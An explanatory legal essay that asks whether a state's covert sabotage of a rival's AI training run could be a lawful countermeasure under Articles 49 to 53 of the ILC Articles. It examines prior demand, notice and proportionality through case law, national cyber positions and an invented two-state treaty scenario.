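# Could secret sabotage of an AI training run be a lawful countermeasure? Notice, reversibility and proportionality under Articles 49 to 53 of the ILC Articles

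## What countermeasures are and what Articles 49 to 53 require

In international law, a countermeasure is an act by one state that would normally be illegal but that the law excuses because another state broke the law first and has not put matters right. Typical examples are suspending that state's trade rights under a treaty and freezing its government's money. The standard list of conditions for this excuse is in Articles 49 to 53 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the ILC Articles. The Commission is a United Nations body of 34 experts who draft statements of international law for governments to consider.

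The usual explanation for countermeasures, given by Dias (2024) in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, is that international law has no general enforcer. The Security Council can act to keep the peace, but otherwise each state has to respond for itself when another violates its rights. Countermeasures are subject to conditions for the same reason, since a state that judges its own case may get it wrong, or may use a small grievance as cover for bullying a weaker neighbour. In its commentary on the articles, reprinted in *Countermeasures* with later court decisions, the Commission acknowledged that countermeasures are open to abuse and that inequality between states makes the danger worse.

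Lawyers used to speak of reprisals, a word that also covered armed retaliation. "Countermeasures" gradually replaced it over the past century, according to GCSP (2024), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. An arbitral tribunal used the newer term in 1978, in an air services dispute between France and the United States. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, adopted it in 1980 in the case about the American hostages in Tehran. The Commission chose state responsibility as a topic in 1949 and finished its work on it in 2001.

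The ILC Articles are still not a treaty. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* records that in November 2025 the General Assembly's legal committee postponed the question of making them one until 2028. Some of the governments that oppose a treaty argued that the articles work well as they are and largely reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that arise when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Tribunals have mostly treated the countermeasures articles as reflecting customary law. In 2002 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that Article 51 sets out a recognised principle of customary law, even though the text it belongs to is not binding. But if the articles only largely reflect custom, a government can accept them in general and still deny that a particular condition ever became custom, or that it applies to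 cyber operations in the same form.

### Wrongs, remedies and neighbouring rights

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. International law attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, such as ministries and armies, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A private company's conduct is otherwise not attributable to the state, but the state may be responsible for failing to prevent that conduct if it had a duty to do so.

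The state that commits the wrongful act is the responsible state. The injured state is the one to which the responsible state owed the obligation, either individually or as a member of a group. If the obligation was owed to a group, the breach must specially affect that member. Only the injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures. The Commission found too little practice by other states to support a rule, and Article 54 leaves open whether those states may take countermeasures.

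A state that commits a wrongful act takes on duties of cessation and reparation. It must stop the act if it is still going on, and repair the harm by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving satisfaction, such as an apology. A countermeasure is a means of getting the responsible state to perform these duties.

Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as breaking off diplomatic relations, ending voluntary aid or imposing an embargo that no treaty forbids. Because it is lawful, it does not have to meet the conditions in Articles 49 to 53. Self-defence permits military force, but only in response to an armed attack. Countermeasures lie between the two. They would otherwise be illegal, so they need a justification, and they may never involve force.

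Dias illustrates the middle ground with Costa Rica, where in 2022 criminal groups based in Russia locked government computers and demanded a ransom. The attacks paralysed the tax and customs systems and kept doctors from their patients' records. If a state was responsible for the attacks, or for failing to stop them, Costa Rica could have taken countermeasures against it. It could have tried a cyber operation to disable the servers behind the attacks, or used other means, such as freezing the responsible state's assets or withholding payments owed to that state.

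The commentary in the United Nations' *Article 22. Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act* explains that an injured state taking a countermeasure remains bound by the obligation it is breaking. The breach is temporarily not wrongful, but only while the countermeasure meets the required conditions. The state that pleads the excuse must prove that it meets them. When Mexico defended a tax as a countermeasure against the United States in *Archer Daniels Midland v Mexico* (2007), the arbitrators required it to prove that the tax met each of the conditions in customary law, so failing one was enough to lose.

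### The five articles

**Article 49** allows an injured state to take countermeasures only "in order to induce" the responsible state to perform its duties of cessation and reparation, not to punish it. The injured state may suspend its own obligation only "for the time being", and must "as far as possible" act so that it can resume performance later. This reversibility requirement is not absolute. In *Countermeasures*, the Commission interprets it to mean that a state with several lawful and effective measures available should choose one it can undo. The Commission adds that inflicting irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

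**Article 50** lists obligations that a state must keep even while taking countermeasures. It may not resort to "the threat or use of force", violate fundamental human rights, take reprisals that humanitarian law prohibits, or breach any other peremptory norm (a rule that states cannot set aside even by agreement). It must also respect the inviolability of diplomats and their premises and archives, and follow any dispute settlement procedure that applies between the two states. The Commission included these last two obligations because they keep a channel open for resolving the dispute.

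**Article 51** requires a countermeasure to be proportionate, meaning "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the seriousness of the wrong and the rights at stake. The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* describes this as a limit on both the choice of measures and their intensity. A 1996 draft required only that countermeasures not be out of proportion, but the Commission preferred the positive wording because it feared the negative one would allow too much latitude. Because the comparison is with the injury, a measure can be excessive even if nothing less would make the other state comply.

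**Article 52** sets the procedure. Before acting, the injured state must "call upon" the responsible state to stop and repair the wrong, a step known as the prior demand, or *sommation*. It must also "notify" that state of its decision to take countermeasures and "offer to negotiate". The two steps may come close together or even at the same time. In urgent cases, the injured state may take "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights". The Commission had in mind a wrongdoer that could empty its bank accounts as soon as it heard of a coming freeze. As worded, this exception lifts the duties to notify and to offer talks but not the prior demand, and whether a state can ever skip the demand is disputed. Countermeasures must stop once the wrong has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the responsible state fails to take part in good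 faith.

**Article 53** requires the injured state to terminate its countermeasures "as soon as" the responsible state has complied with its duties of cessation and reparation. Partial compliance does not trigger this duty. In a 2008 dispute about beef hormones, the WTO's Appellate Body read Article 53 to mean that countermeasures may continue until the other side has complied fully. The Commission thought the other articles on countermeasures already implied the duty to terminate, but gave it a separate article because of its importance.

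### A wrong must come first

Three of these rules are thresholds, so a measure that fails any of them is not a countermeasure, even if the state weighed its effects carefully and announced its plans.

The most basic condition is that there must already be a wrongful act. The ICJ listed this condition first in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a case between Hungary and Slovakia over a system of dams on the Danube. At a conference in The Hague in 1930, every government that replied on the point already regarded a prior wrong as indispensable to reprisals. A well-founded fear of what a rival will do next year does not meet the condition, so action before any breach needs a different justification, if one exists.

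The standard is objective. The other state must actually have breached an obligation, and an honest but mistaken belief that it did is not enough. In the Commission's words, quoted from *Countermeasures*, a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril". The arbitrators in the 1978 air services award remarked that each state establishes its own legal situation for itself, which seems to support a subjective standard, but the Commission rejected that reading. The arbitrators went on to find that France was in breach, and they never decided that an unjustified American belief would have been enough.

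In *Corn Products International v Mexico* (2008), the tribunal applied the rule harshly. Mexico again defended a tax as a countermeasure against the United States, this time in a case brought by a private investor. The tribunal called a prior breach "an absolute precondition", but it had no power to decide whether the United States had committed one, because the United States was not a party to the case. Mexico's defence failed for lack of that finding, even though Mexico may have been right about the United States.

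If a state takes countermeasures because it wrongly believes its target has breached international law, its own act is an unexcused breach. It owes cessation and reparation, and the target, as the injured state, gains a right to take countermeasures of its own. This is a serious risk for a government relying on secret intelligence about a secret project, because it may be right that the project exists but wrong about the one feature that would make it illegal.

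### Only the responsible state may be the target

A countermeasure is excused only towards the state whose wrongful act provoked it, so if it also breaches an obligation to a third state, it remains wrongful towards that state. The ILC's commentary on Article 22 traces this principle to the *Cysne* award of 1930. The arbitrators refused to let Germany justify its conduct towards Portugal as a reprisal, because a reprisal could lawfully target only the state that had provoked it.

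When a state suspends a trade agreement as a countermeasure, foreign companies may lose business or go bankrupt, and the Commission accepted that such side effects are sometimes unavoidable. Outsiders have no complaint if they merely had an interest in the suspended arrangement, but they keep any rights of their own. Mexico's defence in *Corn Products* also failed on this ground, because the tribunal held that the North American Free Trade Agreement gave investors rights separate from those of their home state.

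The distinction matters for computing because, as Dias notes, cyber operations pass through cables, servers and systems often located in several countries and mostly privately owned. If the responsible state trains its model on machines in a neighbouring country, an operation that damages those machines may breach a duty to the neighbour, and the responsible state's conduct will not excuse that breach. If the machines are at home but also serve foreign customers, the same problem arises only if the operation violated a right held by someone abroad, rather than merely causing inconvenience.

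### No force

The ban on forcible countermeasures in Article 50 restates an already settled position. The General Assembly had declared in 1970 that states must refrain from reprisals involving force, and the Commission could cite ICJ judgments and many Security Council resolutions to the same effect. In *Guyana v Suriname* (2007), the tribunal found that Suriname's military action had amounted to a threat of force. Suriname argued that the action was a lawful countermeasure against a wrong by Guyana. The tribunal rejected this defence even though Suriname had only threatened force, relying on Article 50 and the principle that "countermeasures may not involve the use of force".

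A missile strike on a data centre, which houses the computers used to train AI models, therefore cannot be a lawful countermeasure, whatever the provocation, warning or restraint. Nor can any cyber operation that amounts to force, most clearly one that wrecks a building or its machinery much as a bomb would. Governments have not agreed on whether milder effects, such as spoiled data or lost computing time, can also amount to force, so it is unsettled how many operations of this type could qualify as countermeasures. A state that wanted to use force would have to invoke self-defence and show an armed attack, and a rival's training of a model, however alarming, is not one on its face.

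### Why the question has come up for AI

Developers produce a modern AI model in a training run. For weeks or months, large numbers of specialised chips process data and adjust the model's weights, the many numerical settings that determine what it can do. Developers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume from the last good one if something goes wrong. A run is expensive, slow and concentrated in a few places, and a rival government that wants to stop a particular model from being built has weeks or months to interfere.

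Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, built a theory of deterrence on this. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system. Losing control would threaten everyone, while keeping it could give that state a decisive advantage over all the others. They expect rivals who understand this to disable the project first, and they expect that prospect to deter every state from trying.

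The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They present it partly as advice and partly as a description of where the great powers already stand. The threats escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Covert sabotage here means a hidden operation to damage, corrupt or stop another state's project, in which the perpetrator does not identify itself. The three want the milder options developed so that states need not resort to the more severe ones, and they see it as an advantage of covert operations that the diplomatic fallout would be small.

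The strikes on data centres in the upper part of the ladder cannot be countermeasures, because they are force. *Guyana v Suriname* suggests that a state could not justify threatening them as a countermeasure either. Covert sabotage that stays below the level of force is the kind of act that can be a countermeasure. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state should expect sabotage if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", but the ILC Articles require an actual breach, and a rival's belief is not enough. States have so far concluded no treaty that limits the size of training runs, and a state does not break international law merely by training a powerful model. Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in such treaties, since they expect governments to cheat where nobody can verify compliance and no threat of force backs the treaty.

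### An invented example: States A and B

This example assumes that the missing treaty exists, to give covert sabotage a fair test. The states and figures are invented. States A and B have agreed to cap the computation that either may use in a single training run. A government laboratory in B secretly begins a run that will exceed the cap. The run is due to last 100 days and cost $10 million a day, or $1 billion in all. A finds out on day 60, when the run has already passed the cap, B has spent $600 million, and 40 days remain. A considers stopping the run with a covert operation and never admitting to it.

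Several details of the scenario ensure that it meets the threshold conditions for countermeasures. Without the treaty there would be no breach, and A would be limited to retorsion. It could recall its ambassador or cut off aid, but it could not lawfully break an obligation to B. The laboratory belongs to the government, so its conduct is B's conduct. The run has already exceeded the cap and is still going, so the breach is continuing and A can demand that it stop. The treaty has only two parties, so A is plainly the injured state. The treaty also contains no special rules on remedies, which could displace the general ones under Article 55. One can also assume that all the computers are in B and serve nobody else, and that whatever A does to the run falls short of force.

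Even so, A would need an excuse. Dias thinks the attack on Costa Rica, if a state carried it out, probably breached the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. A hidden operation to ruin a government project in B could be accused of breaching the same rule. Suspending the treaty because of B's breach might release A from the cap, but it would not entitle A to interfere with B's computers.

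A also has more conventional countermeasures. It could demand that B stop, announce what will follow, and then freeze B's assets or suspend a trade concession. It could also begin an oversized run of its own. The Commission did not require an injured state to answer in kind, but it thought a measure was more likely to be proportionate if it concerned the same obligation or a closely related one. A would take all of these measures openly and could end any of them on the day B complied. Their drawback is that once A sends its demand, B knows its secret is out and has most of 40 days to protect, hide or finish the run.

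## The view that the conditions apply in full and exclude secret sabotage

If A sent B a demand first, it would lose the advantage of surprise. Lawyers who read Article 52 strictly accept that loss, because they think a state should not break its obligations to another before telling it what is wrong and hearing its answer. On their reading, A's hidden operation cannot be a countermeasure, however modest the damage and however clear B's breach, because A never complained beforehand and never intends to admit what it did.

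### The demand, the notice and the offer to negotiate

Article 52(1)(a) requires the injured state to make its demand "in accordance with article 43", and under Article 43 a state that invokes another's responsibility must give it notice of the claim. The demand therefore has to identify a wrongful act and ask the responsible state to stop it, make reparation for it, or both. The injured state may specify what would end the breach and what reparation it wants, but need not.

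Notice of a claim need not take a particular form. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2645th meeting* (2000), one member says suitable notice can range from a confidential reminder to a formal protest. Some members wanted to require written notice, but James Crawford, then the Commission's special rapporteur on the topic (the member who prepares the drafts), leaned against this and thought most members agreed with him. Private, spoken notice from an ambassador may therefore be enough.

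Article 52(1)(b) also requires notice and an offer to negotiate. The responsible state learns from the demand that it is accused, and from the notice that the injured state has decided to take countermeasures. The notice can be brief. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2024) say in *Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, a joint paper by European and Chinese experts, that the injured state need not specify which countermeasures it intends to take, although being specific might do more to persuade the responsible state. The injured state need only offer to negotiate, and Dias notes that it may take countermeasures while talks are going on.

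If the two governments have already argued at length about the breach, the injured state does not have to repeat its demand. Otherwise, it can send the demand, the notice of countermeasures and the offer to negotiate together, and Article 52 sets no waiting period. But the Commission explained in *Countermeasures* that the other state should have "some opportunity to present a response", so a demand that arrives a minute before the operation would defeat the article's purpose even though it complies with the wording.

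The Commission wanted the accused state to be able to answer the claim first, because countermeasures are exceptional and can do serious harm, and it noted that a state that learns what is coming may reconsider. Crawford argued, as Dias reports, that a state must first demand compliance because countermeasures aim to induce it. A government may not know that it is in breach, and if it would have complied when asked, a countermeasure is unnecessary.

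Chen and colleagues add that a chance to respond helps to avoid immediate escalation. They also see notice as a check on error, which they think matters more in cyberspace because operations there are hard to trace. The same reasoning applies to a secret training run. B might reply that A's analysts had mistaken two runs, each below the cap, for one oversized run. A could disbelieve this, but it would at least hear the explanation before breaking the law.

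### The Naulilaa arbitration

The classic authority for the demand is *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929), the award in an arbitration between Portugal and Germany over events in southern Africa in 1914. Germany was then at war with Britain and France but not yet with Portugal, whose colony of Angola bordered German South West Africa, now Namibia.

In October 1914 the governor of the German colony heard that 24 wagons of food were on their way to him across Angola, where the Portuguese had banned food exports. He sent an official, Schultze-Jena, with about twenty men to ask permission to bring the food in and to arrange a postal route to Germany. On 16 October the party camped about 12 kilometres from the fort of Naulilaa. The camp was on Portuguese soil, though Schultze-Jena probably did not know this. His interpreter barely understood Portuguese.

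Two days later a Portuguese lieutenant, Sereno, rode out and told the Germans to leave. Schultze-Jena had the horses saddled, then changed his mind and agreed to explain himself to Sereno's captain the next day. Sereno meant a captain stationed at Cuamato, about 50 kilometres from Naulilaa, but the interpreter understood that the captain was waiting at Naulilaa. When the Germans reached the fort there on 19 October and found no captain, they grew suspicious and mounted to go back to their camp. Sereno, who was unarmed, caught hold of Schultze-Jena's bridle. According to every witness except the interpreter, Schultze-Jena then aimed his carbine at Sereno while another officer drew a pistol. Sereno ordered his men to fire, and they killed Schultze-Jena and two German officers.

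The authorities of the two colonies did not communicate with each other about the deaths. The Portuguese held an inquiry and concluded that Sereno had done his duty. The German posts passed the news among themselves by radio. On their governor's orders, German troops destroyed the fort of Cuangar on 31 October and four smaller posts in the first half of November. On 18 December they took Naulilaa after heavy fighting. The Portuguese army retreated and gave up a large area, where the local population then revolted. Portugal had to send an expedition the following year to recover it.

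After the war Portugal claimed compensation under the Treaty of Versailles, and Germany answered that its attacks had been legitimate reprisals. In July 1928 three Swiss arbitrators rejected that defence on three grounds:

- Portugal had committed no wrongful act. The killings were an accident that grew out of bad interpreting, some imprudence by Schultze-Jena and a gesture that Sereno could take for a threat.
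- Germany had made no demand. Carroll, in *The Naulilaa Case (Port. v. F.R.G.)*, a summary for law students, notes that it did not ask for satisfaction before attacking. The arbitrators held that a reprisal is unlawful unless an "unfruitful *sommation*" has come before it, in the words that Dias quotes.
- The response was excessive. Jakob Zollmann's history of the case, *Naulila 1914. World War I in Angola and International Law*, treats the content of the award under the heading "Disproportion évidente".

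The arbitration ended in 1930 with damages set at about 48.2 million gold marks, according to a later award, *Schiedsspruch des im Artikel XV des Haager Abkommens vom 20. Januar 1930* (1934). That sum covered all the damage Germany had done to Portugal while Portugal was neutral, including the damage at Naulilaa.

The case is a limited precedent for requiring a demand. Germany would have lost even without that ground, because Portugal had done nothing wrong. The arbitrators were also dealing with armed reprisals, which the law has since banned.

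The facts of the case support the strict view more than its value as precedent does. The governor believed that the Portuguese had murdered three of his people, and Germany still argued before the arbitrators that Sereno had lured them into a trap. If the governor had written to his counterpart in Angola, he would have had the Portuguese account within weeks, and the two sides might have avoided a battle. The same award covers a similar mistake. In August 1914 the commander of a remote post in German East Africa heard a false rumour that Portugal had declared war. He attacked the Portuguese post across the river and killed the sergeant in charge, and the German authorities apologised.

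### What states did in practice

One award is not enough to establish a rule of customary law. The main evidence of state practice is a survey in *Quatrième rapport sur la responsabilité des États* (1992), the fourth report to the Commission by Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, an Italian jurist who was special rapporteur before Crawford. The survey examined how states had behaved before resorting to reprisals and countermeasures. According to Dias's summary, in the overwhelming majority of recorded incidents the injured state had first called on the other state to comply. This was true before and after the adoption of the UN Charter in 1945, and even when the injured state went on to use force or considered the matter urgent.

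Arangio-Ruiz found some urgent cases in which states had frozen assets or taken similar steps without a prior demand. He explained that these states were already in open dispute with their targets and had exchanged accusations with them, which made a separate demand "superfluous". He concluded that custom required the demand even in urgent cases.

The explanation is plausible, since a government in a public dispute knows what its opponent wants. It also makes the rule easier to satisfy, because the history of the dispute may count as the demand, without a separate act. But it does not help a state that has kept quiet, as A has. B does not know that A has found the training run, so they have had no dispute about it.

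A survey of recorded incidents may miss successful covert operations. States announce trade suspensions and asset freezes, or at least cannot hide them, so these measures enter the record together with the demands that preceded them. The survey is therefore good evidence of what states do when they act openly, but weaker evidence that they consider themselves bound to give warning when they act in secret. Even so, unseen practice can do little to change a customary rule, because other states have no chance to accept or reject it.

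### How Article 52(1) took shape

According to a United Nations record of the debate, Arangio-Ruiz grouped the possible conditions under two headings when he presented the subject to the Commission in 1992. The first was a prior demand or protest, and the second was a duty to use and exhaust the available dispute settlement procedures before taking countermeasures. The second caused most of the difficulty over the next nine years.

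The 1996 draft tied countermeasures to dispute settlement and gave the targeted state a unilateral right to start a settlement procedure. By 1999 most members of the Commission thought this indefensible because it gave the wrongdoing state a special right. The draft also distinguished full countermeasures from "interim measures of protection", which a state could take while still negotiating. Crawford told the Commission in July 2000 that the relation between seeking reparation and taking countermeasures was the most controversial issue in the text.

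His own proposal borrowed heavily from the French government. The injured state would first demand compliance. It could take provisional measures to protect its rights in the meantime, and could take full countermeasures if talks did not settle the matter within a reasonable time. According to the International Law Commission record, he said it was generally agreed that a state must call for compliance first, and that the problem was what it could do when the other state refused.

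Governments responded that autumn in the General Assembly's legal committee, and the United Nations' *Report of the International Law Commission* (2001) summarises the debate without naming the speakers. Some supported a duty to negotiate first, and one suggestion was to place the duty on the perpetrator instead of the victim. Others relied on the Air Services award of 1978 and objected that existing law did not require a state to offer talks before acting, or to hold off while talks continued. They argued that such a duty would force the victim into one method of settling the dispute, and might tempt states to break their obligations to make others negotiate. They also said there was little to negotiate about during a genocide.

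Dias cites governments that rejected a strict duty of notice and negotiation between 1992 and 2001, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Italy, Israel, Greece, Egypt, Chile, Sierra Leone, South Korea and the Czech side. The Commission partly accommodated them. The final text of 2001 does not ban countermeasures during negotiations, and it lets a state acting urgently omit the notice and the offer to negotiate. The Commission kept both requirements for all other cases.

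These objections were aimed at Article 52(1)(b). Dias cites several of the same governments, including the United States, Germany and Chile, as accepting the prior demand, along with Russia, India, Iran, Brazil and the Nordic countries. The strict view is therefore well supported on the demand, which had backing from all sides during the drafting. It is less well supported on the notice and the offer to negotiate, because more than a dozen governments denied that these were already law, and Dias doubts that Article 52(1)(b) entirely reflects customary law.

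### The strict view in cyberspace

Some lawyers and governments hold that the prior demand applies to cyber operations exactly as it does elsewhere. Dias's examples are the Czech foreign ministry's 2024 position paper and a 2022 paper by the legal scholar Przemysław Roguski on the procedure for countermeasures against malicious cyber operations. The Czech Republic also supported the prior demand in the debates of the 1990s, although it had doubts about notice and negotiation.

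Chen and colleagues also conclude that the demand applies to cyber countermeasures and that Article 52 allows no exception to it, even in urgent cases. Their paper came out of a working group set up to find where European and Chinese legal experts agree and where they differ. The two teams, who write for themselves and not for their governments, agreed on this rule even though they could not agree on whether existing international law automatically permits countermeasures in cyberspace.

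The Chinese team goes further, arguing that an injured state should always try to settle the dispute peacefully first, because negotiation is available even in an emergency. It regards this requirement as compensation if governments drop advance notice in urgent cyber cases. Without a tighter restriction elsewhere, it argues, the balance between a state's freedom to act and the safeguards against abuse would be worse online than offline. The team also wants the responsible state to be able to perceive even an urgent countermeasure, and to be notified of it at the same time or promptly afterwards. Sabotage that B mistakes for an equipment fault would meet neither requirement.

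A political concern lies behind this view. In 2017 China strongly opposed including countermeasures in a UN experts' report on information security, arguing that states would abuse them and conflicts would escalate. It has since softened its position and is now mostly silent on the subject. Brazil has questioned whether the Commission went beyond codifying existing custom on countermeasures. Chen and colleagues report that some developing countries are reluctant to endorse cyber countermeasures in public because the restrictions are so hard to spell out and impose. Such governments may accept cyber countermeasures only under strict conditions.

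Explicit support from governments is weaker than this might suggest. At least five, including the United States and the United Kingdom, have said that a state may skip even the demand in exceptional urgent cases. A larger group, including France, the Netherlands and Israel, mentions an urgent exception only for notice. Dias calls their position on the demand unclear, which seems fairer than reading their silence as a sign that they still require it. She concludes that the demand remains a condition in cyberspace, because changing a customary rule would take more practice, and more acceptance of it as law, than states have shown so far.

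### How little a demand may require

Dias argues for keeping the demand partly because it requires so little of the injured state. She argues that a very general condemnation may be enough, as long as it covers the wrongful act to which the countermeasure responds. The injured state could rely on an earlier protest against a continuing or recurring violation, or on a collective protest such as a Security Council or General Assembly resolution. Her example is the General Assembly's 2022 condemnation of Russia's aggression against Ukraine.

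If that is right, A might argue that an earlier statement, by A or someone else, counts as its demand. A general protest would help only if it covered this run. A statement by A deploring reckless AI development would not be enough, because it does not allege that B breached the treaty. An earlier protest about another oversized run at the same laboratory would be a stronger basis, since A could describe the new run as the same violation recurring. But in Dias's example, the invasion was in full public view, and Russia could not have doubted what it was accused of. A demand is supposed to give B a chance to explain the new run or stop it, and B has had no such chance because it thinks nobody has noticed the run.

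A UN resolution raises the same difficulty. If the General Assembly called on B by name to halt an ongoing run above the cap, A could rely on that call. A resolution expressing alarm about large training runs in general would not identify a wrongful act or a responsible state. To get the first kind of resolution, A would have to share its intelligence with many other governments, so it would lose more secrecy than if it had written to B.

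A standing public warning, the most tempting option for a state that wants to deter its rivals, comes too early to count as a demand. Suppose A had announced on the day the treaty came into force that it would stop any run that exceeded the cap. A demand invokes the duties to cease and to repair, which arise only once there has been a breach, and nobody had committed one by that day. The announcement also does not address any particular state, so B has no accusation to answer.

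The announcement would work better as notice. A has publicly committed itself to a response, and notice need not describe the measure, so the lack of detail does not matter. Yet the text requires A to notify "the responsible State" of its decision, and B could reasonably take a general threat to mean that A would confront the offender before acting. The warning might shorten what A has to say later, but it can hardly replace a demand made after the breach.

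### What A could still keep secret

A could comply with the conditions in full without publishing anything. On day 60 it could hand B's ambassador a confidential note. In it, A would identify the run, call on B to stop it, state that A has decided to take countermeasures if B does not, and offer to negotiate. A would not have to reveal how it found out about the run or which countermeasures it intends to take.

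Suppose A asks for an answer within five days and B refuses. On day 65, B has spent $650 million, and 35 days and $350 million of computing remain. A could then act when and how it chooses. Under the strict rule, A may keep its method secret and the public uninformed, but it may not hide from B that it has a complaint and has decided to act on it.

During those five days, B might store copies of its checkpoints elsewhere or strengthen its defences, and A's operation might then achieve nothing. This is the best practical objection to the strict view, and its supporters cannot refute it. They can answer that B might also use the five days to stop the run, or to show A that A has misread its intelligence, and that a state which strikes first gives up both possibilities.

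If A ruins the run on day 61 without warning B and then denies it, A has skipped the demand, the notice and the offer to negotiate. On the strict view, A has committed an ordinary breach of its obligations to B. B is still responsible for the oversized run, but it can now make its own demand and take countermeasures against A.

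## The view that notice may be skipped when secrecy is needed

Several governments think that a strict duty to warn would make some countermeasures useless. They agree that an injured state should normally give warning before it acts, but would let it skip the warning if giving one would ruin the measure or reveal a secret capability. On the broadest versions of this view, A would not have to give B those five days.

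### Why a warning can defeat the measure

In December 2020, Roy Schöndorf, a senior Israeli government lawyer, set out Israel's practical argument by comparing cyber operations with trade measures. *Countermeasures* includes Israel's statement in a collection of national positions. Schöndorf accepted that notice is realistic in a trade dispute. The other state can reconsider, and if it does not, the injured state can still impose the measure it had planned, such as a tariff, without the delay making it less effective. But a state that expects a cyber operation may thwart it, so he concluded that announcing a cyber countermeasure in advance would often make it useless.

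A warning may also undermine the injured state's later operations. If state A warns state B and B's computers then fail, B will connect the two events, and its engineers will study the failure with A in mind. A's method may never work again against B, or against any country with which B shares its findings. Britain and Norway both treat the exposure of sensitive capabilities as a reason for withholding notice, separate from the risk that the measure fails.

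The Commission already accepts part of this reasoning in its example of the emptied bank account. The wish for secrecy also predates the cyber debate. According to Dias, some objections to Article 52(1)(b) during the drafting were that states sometimes need to respond promptly and covertly.

A notice need not name the measure, so it would not reveal that A can reach B's computers. A would, however, lose surprise and the chance that B would mistake the damage for an accident. Surprise is a reasonable ground for silence only until the operation is over. The wish to protect a capability can last for years, so a government that justifies its silence this way has a reason never to admit what it did.

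### What Britain said in 2018 and 2021

In May 2018 Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, praised the Commission's work on countermeasures but disagreed with it on one point. He said Britain does not accept that it must always notify the hostile state before responding to a covert cyber intrusion. He thought it could not be right for international law to make a country expose highly sensitive capabilities when defending itself, in cyberspace "as in any other arena".

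Wright required that the covertness and secrecy of the countermeasure themselves be necessary and proportionate to the original wrong. A British government must therefore justify both its secrecy and the harm it causes. A serious intrusion might warrant a secret response, but a trivial one would not.

The UK government restated its position in 2021 in broader terms. Wright had spoken only of notification and had confined the exception to responses to covert cyber intrusion. The 2021 statement expressly extends the exception to the prior demand, which Britain now treats as a form of notice. It also adds countermeasures that "themselves depend on covert cyber capabilities", whatever the original wrong was. This last addition matters to A because B broke a treaty by running its own computers, not by intruding into anyone else's.

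A decision to act without notice must now also be "necessary and proportionate to the purpose of inducing compliance in the circumstances". A government therefore has to explain how silence helps to bring the other state back into line, rather than point to the gravity of the wrong, as it could under Wright's version, or to its own convenience. Even then, Britain claims only that notice "may not be" obligatory in these situations.

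Neither statement settles how long a state may keep a countermeasure secret. The 2021 condition concerns the lack of prior notice. Wright spoke of the secrecy of the countermeasure itself, which could include secrecy afterwards, but the state would then have to show that the continued secrecy was also necessary and proportionate.

### Other governments that relax the rule

Schöndorf cited the United States and Britain as sharing Israel's view that there is "no absolute duty" to notify in advance. American support is weaker than this suggests. In 2016 Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said that the law generally requires a prior demand, and that whether a given demand is sufficient depends on the circumstances. In March 2020 Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, noted that states disagreed about whether secrecy or urgency could remove the need for notice, but did not take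 a side. The official American position of 2021 excuses a state from making this demand when it must act urgently to preserve its rights, but contains no exception for secrecy.

The Pentagon's chief lawyer returned to the subject in 2023, in the US Department of Defense's *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*. She said that a state could possibly act without a demand if making one would compromise an urgent operation. She also asked what should happen if a demand would alert the other state to a coming clandestine operation, but left that question open. The United States has therefore publicly considered something close to the British view without adopting it.

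Italy and Switzerland both published positions in 2021 under which an injured state must ordinarily call for an end to the wrongful act and announce its countermeasures. Both allow an exception when the state needs to respond immediately to enforce its rights and prevent further damage. This exception is based on urgency, and neither position mentions secret capabilities.

Costa Rica adopted the widest wording in July 2023, a year after the ransomware attacks on its government. It lists the requirements to make a demand, give notice and offer to negotiate, then says that a state need not meet any of them if doing so "would defeat the purpose of the intended countermeasures". The exception does not depend on urgency, a covert capability or a cyber operation by the other side. Costa Rica is a small country that had recently been a victim, so the flexible view is more than a convenience for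 the major cyber powers, although it would suit them.

Norway's 2021 position comes close to this view on notice. Under it, a state should normally tell the wrongdoer what it violated, why it is being blamed and that countermeasures are coming. But the state may omit prior notification if doing so "might" reveal sensitive methods or capabilities, or keep the measure from having the necessary effect. The word "might" sets a low threshold for omitting notice. Norway's example is an operation to disrupt the capability of a state interfering in an election.

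### Which exceptions each government accepts

These governments have made different claims, though lawyers sometimes cite them together as authority that notice is not required in cyberspace. Some would let a state skip the demand. Others mention skipping only notice, and only when there is no time to give it. A few would let a state skip notice to stay hidden, even if it has plenty of time.

No new state clearly adopted the flexible view in the statements of 2025. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Colombia's *Colombia's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025) accepts proportionate countermeasures. It encourages the injured state to first try direct dialogue or ask a third state to help, even when there are sufficient grounds to attribute the operation. Colombia mentions no exception for urgency or secrecy, but it does not make dialogue a strict condition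 of countermeasures.

Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea followed with their own views on cyber law in July 2025, which CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, summarises in *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. South Korea argued that anonymity in cyberspace often puts the injured state at a structural disadvantage, so countermeasures may be necessary to protect it. A government could use that argument to justify secrecy, but CADE's summary mentions no exception to the notice requirement.

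New Zealand, by contrast, does not think that sovereignty forbids necessary measures with minimally destructive effects against malicious cyber actors. A limited defensive operation might then breach no obligation, so it would not have to be justified as a countermeasure and would not require notice. This does not help A, because destroying $600 million of work is hardly minimal and B's laboratory has not attacked anyone.

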